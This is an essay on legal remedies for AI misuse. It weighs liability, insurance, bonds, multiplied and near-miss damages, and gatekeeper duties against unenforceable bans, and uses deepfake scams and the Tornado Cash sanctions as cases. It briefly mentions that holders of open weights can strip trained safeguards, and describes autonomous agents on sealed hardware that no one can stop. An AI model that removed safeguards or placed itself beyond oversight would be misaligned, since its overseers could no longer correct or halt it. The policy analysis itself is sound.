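# Liability, insurance and bonds for AI when rules against misuse cannot be enforced

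## When does a rule against misusing AI become unenforceable?

Governments mostly deal with the misuse of artificial intelligence through conduct rules, which forbid or require certain acts and punish breaches whether or not harm follows. A ban on using a model for fraud is one example. Under civil liability, a court makes one party pay for a loss that another has suffered. The case for liability looks strongest where conduct rules are hard to enforce, because a developer has published its model for anyone to copy, the provider is in another country, or the police cannot find the user. Lawmakers have met versions of this problem before in cryptocurrency, hazardous industry, and trades whose members must carry insurance or post a deposit. But liability also requires a defendant whom a court can find and who has money.

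### A fraud by video call

Haotian AI is face-swapping software, marketed to scammers by its makers, that replaces the user's face with someone else's during a live call on WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams. In 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, a reporter who obtained a copy describes a Teams call in which a person at a gaming laptop appeared with the reporter's face, including the stubble. The investigation, in the passage reprinted in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, found that the makers had earned more than $4 million from the tool and had probably built it on open-source face-swap software. The reporters also linked it to money launderers and to South East Asia's scam compounds, large sites where crews run online frauds.

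Suppose a buyer of such a tool poses as a police officer on a video call and persuades a retired woman to transfer $80,000. The model that generates the false face has open weights, meaning that its developer published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download, change and run it. The fraudster either runs an altered copy on his own laptop or pays a host abroad to run it for him. The second arrangement is called offshore deployment, which means offering an AI service to people in a country from a place where that country's courts and regulators have little power.

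Fraud is a crime, so a conduct rule already covers what the fraudster did. If the police never find him, his victim's other hope is to sue the developer or the host. Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so she would have to show what the developer or host should have done differently. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Neither helps her much if the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Such a defendant also has no reason to fear damages beyond what it can pay.

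Lawmakers usually turn to liability insurance or bonds when those who cause harm might be unable to pay damages. Under liability insurance, an insurer pays the damages that its customer owes. An insurance mandate is a legal duty to carry a stated amount of cover before engaging in an activity. A bond is money, or a third party's guarantee, that someone puts up before starting an activity and forfeits if they break a duty or cause harm. A catastrophe bond is instead an investment that pays an insurer after a disaster. Well-known problems with insurance include moral hazard, which is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, and tail risk, which is a very unlikely loss so large that it exceeds what a firm or its insurer could pay.

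These devices all depend on a reachable party, meaning a person or firm in the chain leading to the harm whom a court can identify, summon and collect money from. In the retired woman's case, the candidates are the fraudster, the seller of the altered software, the developer of the original model and the host. There are also gatekeepers, intermediaries such as her bank or the video-call company, which can block misconduct by refusing service.

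### What enforcement needs

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, list four conditions that any rule addressed to a person depends on. There must be an identifiable person or organisation to address, somebody must be able to observe and document a breach, and some authority must have jurisdiction over the person addressed. That person must also be able to respond, which means understanding the demand, weighing the consequences, and having enough control to change the running system. Licences and pre-release checks depend on these conditions as much as punishment does, because a regulator can only demand a safety assessment from a developer it can find.

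Hu and Rong consider an extreme class of AI system, spread over blockchains and strangers' computers so that no company runs the whole. They describe two ways enforcement fails. In an accountability gap, nobody can identify a responsible person. In an incapacitation gap, the responsible person is known but cannot stop the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency-mixing program that kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to prison.

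They hold that either gap is enough to defeat rules addressed to people, and that deterrence fails too, since punishing the maker leaves the system running. This is right about orders to stop, but it seems too strong about deterrence, because a developer who expects prison or a ruinous judgment may decide not to launch while she still has full control. It is also too strong about damages, which a court can collect from someone who has lost control of a system about as easily as from someone who has kept it. A damages claim therefore doesn't require the defendant to be able to change the running system, but it does require that the defendant can pay. The accountability gap is the more serious obstacle for liability, because it leaves the victim with nobody to sue unless the law makes someone else in the chain answerable.

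### Four situations

The conditions come apart quite differently depending on who runs the model and where.

| Situation | Identifiable person | Detectable breach | Jurisdiction | Power to change the running system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model served at home | The provider, yes; its users, less surely | Often, from the provider's records | Yes | Yes |
| Published weights | The publisher, usually | Publication, yes; later use, mostly no | Only if the publisher is at home | Until release, and not after |
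| Service hosted abroad | Often, sometimes behind shell companies | Partly, from payments, traffic and victims | Little | Yes |
| Anonymous modified copy | No | Usually only once a victim complains | Nobody to exercise it over | Yes, over that one copy |

A closed model's weights stay private, so users can reach it only through an interface the developer controls. The developer can use that control to act against misuse. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, OpenAI found a network in the Cambodian town of Poipet using ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls, then banned its accounts and blocked new registrations. A government can also use that control through the developer. When the Trump administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company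 switched both off, SecurityWeek reported.

Plenty of fraud still gets through. *How global scammers use US tech to fleece people* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the American documentary series Frontline carried by ABC News, followed a man whom traffickers had taken to a compound in Myanmar. In one month he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries, using software built on American AI models. Across the compounds, the models behind such software were chiefly ChatGPT and Gemini, both closed. The scammers often had no direct dealings with the AI companies. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that worked on the investigation, examined tools that middlemen sell to the scammers, including a translation program that draws on four AI-powered services and covers more than 100 languages. It described the sellers as an opaque set of transnational companies. The weak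 condition here is detection, because a request to translate a love letter looks much the same whoever sends it. Incentives matter too. The reporters found no evidence that the American companies had broken the law, and watchdogs told them that the companies could do more against abuse but had little legal or commercial reason to.

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up several powers over the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists them: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards trained into them. The developer is then in an incapacitation gap, where its identity is known but it can do nothing about a copy on a laptop in another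 country.

A service hosted abroad presents nearly the opposite problem. The operator can see its customers and could cut them off immediately, but the victim's country has no good way to make it do so. Pressure then falls on whatever part of the chain is in that country, which is often more than one would expect. The Associated Press analysed more than 200,000 connections from devices at four Myanmar compounds and found that US-registered companies had carried one signal in five. Pressure also leads people to relocate. After a well-publicised crackdown along the Thai border in the autumn of 2025, satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds deeper inside Myanmar.

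The remaining case is the anonymous copy, which a fraudster runs on his own machine with no provider watching him and no host asking for his name. According to a Europol threat assessment that Riehle summarises, some criminal groups already build their own infrastructure to avoid the identity checks of commercial hosts. For the single copy, this is only an accountability gap, because the fraudster can delete it immediately if the police find him. The retired woman's case therefore involves both gaps, since the known developer cannot recall the copy and nobody knows who the fraudster is, though he could stop at any moment.

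Enforceability is a matter of degree. According to 404 Media, buyers of Haotian AI are really paying for technical support, since the underlying face-swap tools are probably free. Support requires a seller who answers messages and takes payments, which makes the seller a good deal easier to trace than a lone downloader. At the far end of the scale, Hu and Rong place Spore.fun, a set of AI agents that hold their own cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing and run on sealed hardware where even the people who launched them cannot inspect or stop them. Few frauds need anything so elaborate. Most fall somewhere in between, where police catch some offenders and miss others, and a rule may still be worth having if police catch only one offender in twenty.

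### The decision to publish

Open weights are published in a single act, usually by a known company on a known date, and the company can call it off until then, whereas their later use is scattered and private. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel give the example of gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI delayed in July 2025 for extra safety testing. The company tested how far someone could turn it to malicious use, concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available, and released it. Hundreds of modified versions followed. OpenAI chose to delay the release, but none of the four conditions would have stopped a US regulator from ordering the delay. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability and presented no comparable tests.

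Courts have stopped publication before. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma cite a case from 2000 in which a federal court in New York barred a developer from publishing a program that defeated the encryption on DVDs. An appeals court upheld the ruling the next year. They also warn that a rule can act as a ban on publishing without being written as one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most advanced models to certify safety measures that continued after release. Publishers of open weights could not have met that duty, because they cannot patch or police the copies. They can meet a duty to test before release, and a regulator can check that they have done so.

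Neither the European Union nor the United States requires much of developers who release open models. The EU's AI Act frees open-source providers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties, though they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*. On 4 August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency based on American press accounts, describes the framework as voluntary and limited to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt, though the government may include them later if their capabilities jump. The exemption is odd because open-weight models, unlike closed ones, cannot be withdrawn after release.

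### How good open models are, and who makes them

At the start of December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common capability index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

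Other measures give a similar or somewhat longer lag. The research group Epoch AI put the average at four months in the spring of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. For hacking, the lag depends on the test. AISI found in July that leading open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was well behind the leading American models at attacking software, although it beat the earlier GLM-5.2.

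AISI treats the lag as a few months to prepare, when defenders have the strongest tools and attackers can't yet get them without safeguards. That makes sense for attacks on well-defended networks, but it does little for the retired woman, because a convincing face swap already runs on a gaming laptop and scammers don't have to wait for the next release.

The origin of the leading models matters at least as much as their quality. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Chinese models were the three most used in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. American companies, including Nvidia, Meta and now Amazon, also publish weights, but the strongest open model is Chinese. Its publisher is outside American jurisdiction, and nobody can recall its weights. An American rule against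 publishing weights would bind Amazon but not Moonshot, and on Raschka's figures the best open model would remain available.

The United States has some leverage over foreign publishers but has so far chosen not to use it. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By November, officials were discussing a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose which Chinese models they use.

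That proposal at least applies to companies that can be identified. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent and says that it runs Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States. Thomson Reuters runs a retrained Qwen on its own infrastructure. Companies like these have registered offices, assets and lawyers. Cooley warns that a company that hosts open weights itself may have no promise from the developer to cover its losses if the output does harm. A customer who loses money through such a company's chatbot still knows whom to sue, even though the weights came from abroad and nobody can withdraw them.

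## When does making someone pay work better than forbidding the conduct?

A victim who knows whom to sue may recover damages, but only after the harm. The economic argument for liability is that companies take more care beforehand if they expect to pay afterwards. The standard comparison of liability with conduct rules is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). Shavell argues that which method controls a risk better depends on whether regulators or private parties know more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm could pay for it in full, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer.

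Firms usually know more than regulators about the dangers of their own operations, which favours liability. A regulator that cannot tell how dangerous each firm is has to set one standard for all of them. Shavell (1983) shows in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that the best such standard is the level of care suited to a firm of average danger, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little. Under liability, each firm chooses its level of care using what it knows about its own operations. This works less well if firms misjudge the risk. In an extension of the model where the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not, a firm that underestimates the harm takes too little care even if it can pay for the harm. An AI developer probably knows more about its model than any agency does, although neither knows much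 about what strangers will do with it.

Liability can also be cheaper to administer. Regulators inspect many firms that will never hurt anyone, whereas courts examine a firm's conduct only after harm has occurred. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that courts can therefore examine conduct in more detail. But American estimates from 1985 to 2000 put the cost of running the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar that reached a victim.

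Regulation has an advantage over liability when a firm lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes or might escape being sued. A safety standard applies to a poor firm as much as to a rich one, and to a polluter even if no victim could ever trace the pollution to it. Shavell thinks that practice broadly follows this logic, with governments leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

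### What a firm saves by being careful

Suppose that a firm spends e dollars a year on care. The chance of an accident in that year is p(e), which falls as spending rises, and an accident does D dollars of harm. The expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by D, so care and expected harm together cost

e + p(e)·D.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) summarises Shavell's model, in which a firm under strict liability pays for any harm it causes. The firm's costs are therefore the same as society's: its spending on care plus the expected harm. To minimise that total, the firm spends on care until the last dollar reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, which is also the best level of care for society.

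That result requires a firm that can pay D and victims who always sue. To allow for other cases, Shavell's model uses

e + p(e)·q·min(D, A),

where q is the chance that a victim sues, A is the firm's assets, and min(D, A) is whichever of the two is smaller.

A precaution that costs $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1% reduces expected harm by $10 million a year, so it is well worth having. The table shows the damages that four firms under strict liability would expect to pay each year.

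| Firm's assets | Accidents that lead to a suit | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Saving | Does the firm spend the $3m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1bn | All | $20m | $10m | $10m | Yes |
| $200m | All | $4m | $2m | $2m | No |
| Over $1bn | One in five | $4m | $2m | $2m | No |
| $200m | One in five | $0.8m | $0.4m | $0.4m | No |

The $200 million and $1 billion figures come from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), which uses an electric utility with a nuclear plant as an example. The other figures are illustrative. With $200 million in assets, the utility loses everything whether an accident costs $200 million or $1 billion, so it ignores the other $800 million. For this precaution to pay for itself, the utility would need assets of at least $300 million, while a firm with ample assets would need to expect a suit after at least 30% of accidents.

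Limited assets also affect whether a firm enters a dangerous business. With the precaution in place, the plant costs society $13 million a year, $3 million for care and $10 million in expected harm, so it is worth running only if it brings in more than that. But the utility with $200 million in assets skips the precaution and expects to pay only $4 million a year in damages, so it will run a plant that brings in $5 million.

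Negligence works rather better here, at least at getting firms to take care. If a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, a firm that takes it owes nothing for an accident that happens anyway. The $200 million utility therefore compares the $3 million precaution with the $4 million in damages it would expect to pay without it, and takes the precaution. The assets a firm needs for the precaution to be worth taking fall from $300 million under strict liability to $150 million under negligence. Shavell proves that this holds generally, because care removes liability entirely under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. But the court has to know what reasonable care is, which is hard to say for a kind of AI model that has existed for six months. A careful firm also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so its victims get nothing and it has no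 reason to do less of the dangerous activity.

In the table, the firm that cannot pay and the firm that victims seldom sue behave identically, and scholars have often treated them as one problem. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the "disappearing defendant", who is seldom sued, from the judgment-proof one, who cannot pay. They are right to separate them, because one obvious remedy works only on the disappearing defendant.

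### Multiplying the damages

If victims collect in only one case out of five, a court can award five times the harm in the cases that reach it. In general, it multiplies damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that victims collect. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham. In the example, the firm has a one-in-five chance of paying a $5 billion award, so it expects to pay $1 billion per accident, and the precaution again saves it $10 million a year.

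Multiplying the damages to $5 billion has no effect on a firm worth exactly $1 billion, because it cannot pay more than it has. The firm could compensate every victim in full, but it still has a one-in-five chance of losing $1 billion, and the precaution still saves it $2 million. It would need to be worth $1.5 billion before it took the precaution and $5 billion before it bore the full expected cost of the harm. The less often victims succeed, the richer a defendant must be for the multiplier to work.

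American courts can award punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them only when the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. They would apply to a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not to one whose factory explodes in front of the whole town. Courts instead mostly consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Calandrillo (2012) would have courts award punitive damages whenever defendants might escape liability, even for conduct that was not egregious. He also wants to abolish the Supreme Court's ceiling on them, which he puts at ten times the victim's compensation.

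Fivefold damages would fit under that ceiling, since the punitive part is four times the compensation. But if courts reach one in twenty fraudsters like the one who cost the retired woman $80,000, his damages would be twenty times her loss, or $1.6 million, and the punitive part would be nineteen times the compensation. That exceeds the ceiling and is probably far more than a court could seize from him.

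Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to make up for the suits that victims never bring. A tax on expected harm also suits firms with few assets, because expected harm is much smaller than the harm an accident causes. The $200 million utility could never pay $1 billion after an accident, but it could pay $20 million a year in tax, or $10 million if it took the precaution. However, the government would have to know the expected harm to set the tax, whereas a court only has to measure harm that has already happened. Lawmakers can also require insurance or a bond.

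### Damages for near misses

The limit on assets matters most for catastrophes. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, writes that the largest harms AI systems might cause greatly exceed what the companies would fetch if a court sold them off. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has therefore long argued for punitive damages in near-miss cases, where a developer's practices cause a smaller harm and nearly cause a catastrophe. The court would add an amount that reflects the risk of the catastrophe, so the developer would pay for that risk while it still has money.

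For example, suppose a developer worth $50 billion follows a practice that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Since the developer can lose at most $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $5 million a year, which is $95 million less than the harm. Suppose the practice also causes a smaller accident about once every ten years, which victims can trace to the developer and the developer can pay for. If courts add $950 million to the damages for each smaller accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $95 million a year, which makes up the difference.

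The proposal extends the logic of the multiplier. A company that goes bankrupt escapes most of its liability for a catastrophe, so the court charges it more for the accidents it does have to pay for. But the court has to estimate the probability and cost of a catastrophe that did not happen, with no past AI catastrophes to estimate from. If the true chance in the example is 1 in 100,000, the right addition is $95 million, and an error of that size could easily go uncorrected in an honest trial with good experts on both sides.

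The developer may still be unable to pay. If the practice causes a smaller accident only once in a thousand years, the added damages have to be $95 billion, and the developer is worth $50 billion. Near-miss damages therefore work best for dangers that often cause smaller accidents, and can do little about a catastrophe that no smaller accident precedes.

The law of punitive damages is another obstacle. If the smaller accident did $10 million of harm, an extra $950 million would be 95 times the compensation, far above the ceiling that Calandrillo criticises. If nobody was hurt, there may be nobody who can sue. A developer facing an extra $950 million would also have a strong reason to settle quietly with the victims or hide the incident, just when regulators and other developers would most like to know about it. Legislators could fix some of these problems by changing the ceiling, creating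 a public right to sue, and punishing concealment severely.

Polinsky and Shavell also object to punitive damages against companies in general because shareholders and customers often bear the cost, rather than the employees at fault. This is a good argument against using such damages to punish, but a weaker one against using them to deter, because shareholders who expect to lose $950 million have reason to choose more careful managers.

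Near-miss damages seem most promising against a large developer that keeps records and runs its own models. Weil says that a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, exposed weakened safeguards and failed containment, the same failures that the gravest scenarios would involve. A court could examine such failures, even if it had to guess how likely they were to lead to disaster. It would have much less evidence if an unknown person had nearly caused a disaster with a modified copy of a published model.

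### Finding a different defendant

Liability aimed at the person who misuses a model fails for much the same reasons as prohibition. If the police cannot find someone who uses a model for fraud, the victim is unlikely to find him either. If he is in a country whose courts will not cooperate, neither a criminal sentence nor a civil judgment can be enforced against him. If the police do catch him and he has no money, prohibition works better than liability, because he can still be imprisoned but cannot pay damages.

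In Shavell's model, regulation alone is best, and adding liability gains nothing, when suits are rare enough or injurers' assets are low enough. But the model assumes that everyone must meet the safety standard before engaging in the activity. That assumption fits a chemical plant that needs a permit much better than it fits somebody who downloads a face-swap program. The result does not apply where the rule is unenforceable, so it gives no reason to prefer a ban over liability when people would neither obey the ban nor pay the damages.

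Replacing a prohibition with liability helps only if it also moves the duty from a misuser the law cannot reach to a reachable party who can reduce the risk. This is one of the remedies in Shavell's 1986 paper. Employers already pay for accidents that their employees cause, and courts sometimes make shareholders pay for a company's wrongs. Shavell expects such rules to reduce risk to the extent that the additional defendant has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A defendant with money but no control can compensate the victim but can do little to prevent the next accident except leave the business.

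A company can also move risk to a smaller firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Investigators soon discovered that the small company's factory floor was coated in the pesticide, and that both firms were illegally releasing it into Virginia's James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. According to Alberini and Austin, it never paid, because by then it was worth $32. Allied supplied the plant's raw materials and bought the finished pesticide, so it was in a good position to insist on a cleaner plant.

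An AI company could do something similar by leaving its riskiest customers to resellers with little money. The middlemen who sell AI tools to scam compounds already look a bit like such resellers, although there is no evidence that American AI companies set them up for this purpose. If only the reseller is liable, the developer has little reason to find out who the end customers are.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could prevent the accident at the lowest cost. In the retired woman's case this is the fraudster, who could prevent the loss by not committing the fraud. Once he is out of reach, the best candidate may be her bank. Suppose that one in 1,000 large transfers to a new recipient is a fraud that costs the customer $80,000, an expected loss of $80 per transfer. If a $20 phone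 call to the customer stops half of these frauds, it prevents an average of $40 in losses and is worth making. The bank will make the call if it has to refund the losses, but otherwise it may prefer to save the $20.

It is not always obvious who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Garoupa and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Least Cost Avoidance*, show that when either of two parties could prevent an accident, making the one with lower costs liable is not always the best way to get the less expensive precaution. For instance, the video-call company might be able to detect a false face. If neither it nor the bank knows what the other's checks cost, neither can be sure which of them a court would later hold liable, so both might act or both might wait.

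The bank is also a gatekeeper. Reinier Kraakman, another legal scholar, developed the theory of gatekeeper liability in the 1980s. He argued that it makes sense only when ordinary penalties fail to deter wrongdoers and gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to stop them. Gatekeepers must also be able to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, and to block it whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have. The last condition is the hardest to meet with published models, because a fraudster refused by a host can run the model on his own laptop. The bank is harder to bypass because the retired woman keeps her money there, though the fraudster may persuade her to move it into cryptocurrency first.

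Gatekeepers who must pay for other people's misconduct have a reason to block too much. In the bank example, a bank that makes the phone call still pays an average of $60 per transfer: $20 for the call and $40 for the frauds that get through. If it earns $5 on a transfer and cannot raise its fee to cover the difference, it will do better to refuse. The customer it refuses may be sending a deposit on a house and would gladly have paid the $60. Banks would probably start by refusing the customers who look riskiest, such as old people and those sending money abroad, most of whom are honest.

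A developer that publishes open weights is in an even worse position, because it charges nothing for downloads and so cannot raise a fee to spread the cost of misuse over its honest users. If it had to pay for all the harm that strangers do with its model, it might well not publish, even if the benefit to everyone else far exceeded the harm. Under a negligence rule, a developer that tested its model properly before release would owe nothing, but victims of the misuse that still occurred would have to look elsewhere for compensation.

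Once lawmakers have found a reachable party, they still have to choose between ordering it to take a precaution and making it pay for harm. For example, they could order banks to phone their customers or make them refund the losses. Shavell's considerations favour refunds because the bank knows its customers better than a regulator does, it can easily pay $80,000, and the victim knows which bank to sue. For a publisher of model weights, the same considerations point more towards a rule. The publisher also knows its product best, but a victim can rarely tell which model produced the face on her screen, and the worst harms could exceed the publisher's assets. If the publisher is based in the country, a regulator can require it to test before release. Shavell's model also gives a reason to add liability where victims can trace at least some of the harm. Developers who know that their models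 are unusually dangerous then have a reason to do more than the rule requires, so the required testing can be lighter than it would have to be without liability.

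## What happened when regulators tried to control crypto code that nobody can withdraw?

A company that publishes model weights cannot recall them. In August 2022 the US government tried to control a program that nobody could recall either, the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash. Researchers could follow the results closely because the program runs on a public ledger. Governments have since prosecuted its founders, and regulators and investors have sued the members of similar projects.

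### A program without an owner

A blockchain is a public ledger of payments kept jointly by thousands of independent computers. The Ethereum blockchain, whose currency is ether, also stores programs called smart contracts, which run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that acts as a mixer. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a pool and keeps a secret key. Whoever has the key can later withdraw 1 ether to a new address, and nothing on the ledger connects the two payments. The mixer needs many depositors to hide who made a withdrawal. If the pool has only one depositor, the withdrawal is obviously hers, but with 1,000, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing the right one.

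The developers could change the pool contracts until 2020, when they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, according to Willett's opinion for a federal appeals court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). Since then nobody has been able to alter, remove or stop the pools. The developers also set up a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote using a tradable token called TORN. Members can change some optional features but not the pools.

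Some people use mixers for ordinary privacy. One plaintiff in Willett's case had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. But nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering. The best-known launderers were the Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers who stole $625 million from the online game Axie Infinity. According to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), a statement from the Dutch judiciary, almost $450 million of that passed through Tornado Cash.

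On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash, prohibiting Americans from dealing with it. OFAC had previously blacklisted people, companies and governments, but never a program that held users' money without a custodian.

### What the sanctions changed

Use of the mixer fell quickly and stayed low. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity before and after the announcement, using Ethereum's records from January 2020 to December 2023. The study had no unsanctioned mixer for comparison, so it infers the effect of the sanctions from the timing of the fall. The price of TORN, the mixer's token, reached a local peak the day before the announcement, which suggests that the market did not expect it.

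TORN's total value then fell by about 60% within days, from a peak of $40 million. The researchers estimate a loss of about $15 million by comparing the four weeks before and after the sanctions, allowing for bitcoin and ether prices. When they compare the year before and after, they estimate a loss of $41 million. That is more than all the tokens were worth just before the sanctions, so it probably includes some earlier decline.

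Transactions fell by 72%. Average weekly deposits dropped from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. New depositing addresses fell from about 297 a week to 70. Brownworth and colleagues give two likely reasons. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, so users had to find another way to reach the contracts, and some exchanges began blocking transactions involving the sanctioned addresses. Both obstacles would deter a casual user more than a professional thief, but nobody can check which users left because the ledger records only addresses.

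Users withdrew large sums straight after the announcement, but deposits gradually built up again. The pools for 0.1, 1 and 10 ether held more on average after the sanctions than before, though this comparison slightly overstates the recovery because the earlier average goes back to January 2020, when the mixer was still new. The pool for 100 ether held about 4,300 ether less on average, which is more than the other three gained between them. Brownworth and colleagues suggest that it may no longer have had enough users to hide large depositors. If so, the sanctions did the most damage to the pool that was most useful for hiding hundreds of millions of dollars.

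### Why cooperation weakened further from the user

Sanctions could also have stopped Tornado Cash payments from reaching the ledger. On Ethereum, firms called builders usually choose waiting transactions and assemble them into blocks. The network picks a proposer at random to select one builder's block. The proposer knows who built the block and how much it pays, but not what is inside. About 7,500 computers called nodes then check the block and add it to their copies of the ledger.

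| Who | What they do | Response to the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Deposit and withdraw | Transactions fell by 72% and stayed low |
| Builders | Choose the transactions in a block | Mixed at first; most large builders refused Tornado Cash payments after August 2023 |
| Proposers | Choose a builder's block | The two largest accepted the payments throughout; some others never did |
| Nodes | Check blocks and keep the ledger | No sign of any refusal |

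Brownworth and colleagues use the word "cooperation" rather than "compliance" when someone avoids helping to process Tornado Cash payments, because most sanctions rules do not apply to foreigners and the researchers cannot tell which participants are American.

An American who deposits money in Tornado Cash is plainly dealing with it. It is much less clear that a builder does so by including a stranger's payment in a block, or that a node does so by accepting a block someone else built. Refusing is also more drastic for a node than for a builder. A builder can leave out one payment and include the rest, but a node has to reject the whole block and stop following the same chain as everyone who accepts it.

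The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash payments rose between September 2022 and December 2023. Brownworth and colleagues cite earlier research that found the sanctions delayed these payments by only seconds.

The second event the researchers studied was a court ruling. Six users of Tornado Cash had sued the Treasury, and on 17 August 2023 a federal trial court in Texas upheld the sanctions. According to the law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the judge accepted that Tornado Cash was an entity, that its smart contracts were property and that the DAO had an interest in them. By the end of August, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash payments.

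Tornado Cash payments still went through. The researchers estimate that the share of blocks containing them fell only about an eighth below its rising trend, and the evidence for even that fall is weak because it is significant only at the 10% level. Excluding two builders, Titan and Faith, the share fell by about two-thirds. By late 2023, Titan built only 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks but nearly all of the major builders' blocks that contained Tornado Cash payments.

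One willing builder is enough because a payment only has to get into one block. Ethereum adds a block about every twelve seconds, so a builder with 10.6% of them adds one roughly every two minutes. If Titan had also refused and the only willing builder had 1% of blocks, the average wait would have been about twenty minutes, which would matter little to someone hiding stolen money. Brownworth and colleagues call Ethereum's resistance to censorship fragile because it came to depend on so few firms. But anyone may become a builder, so regulators would have had to keep every newcomer out as well.

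The largest proposers could have refused blocks from Titan, since they knew who had built them. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a summary on the New York Fed's blog by two of the researchers, attributes their decision to accept them to principle rather than money. Blocks with Tornado Cash payments paid 15% to 23% less in fees than other blocks. This doesn't rule out money as the motive, because a proposer who always takes the highest offer will sometimes take one of these blocks when it is the best available. Some proposers may also have thought that American sanctions did not apply to them.

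The builders' reaction to the ruling is more informative. Many of these firms, which have reputations and businesses to protect, changed course within weeks after a court ruled that the sanctions were lawful. This suggests that people and firms that regulators can reach respond to a clear rule, even when nobody can control the program it concerns.

### The appeals court and the delisting

That rule lasted fifteen months, until the appeals court reversed the trial court's decision on 26 November 2024. The statute allows the president to block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett held that the unchangeable pool contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or exclude anyone from using them. The court added, in a passage that the crypto critic Molly White reproduces, that the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from retrieving their money.

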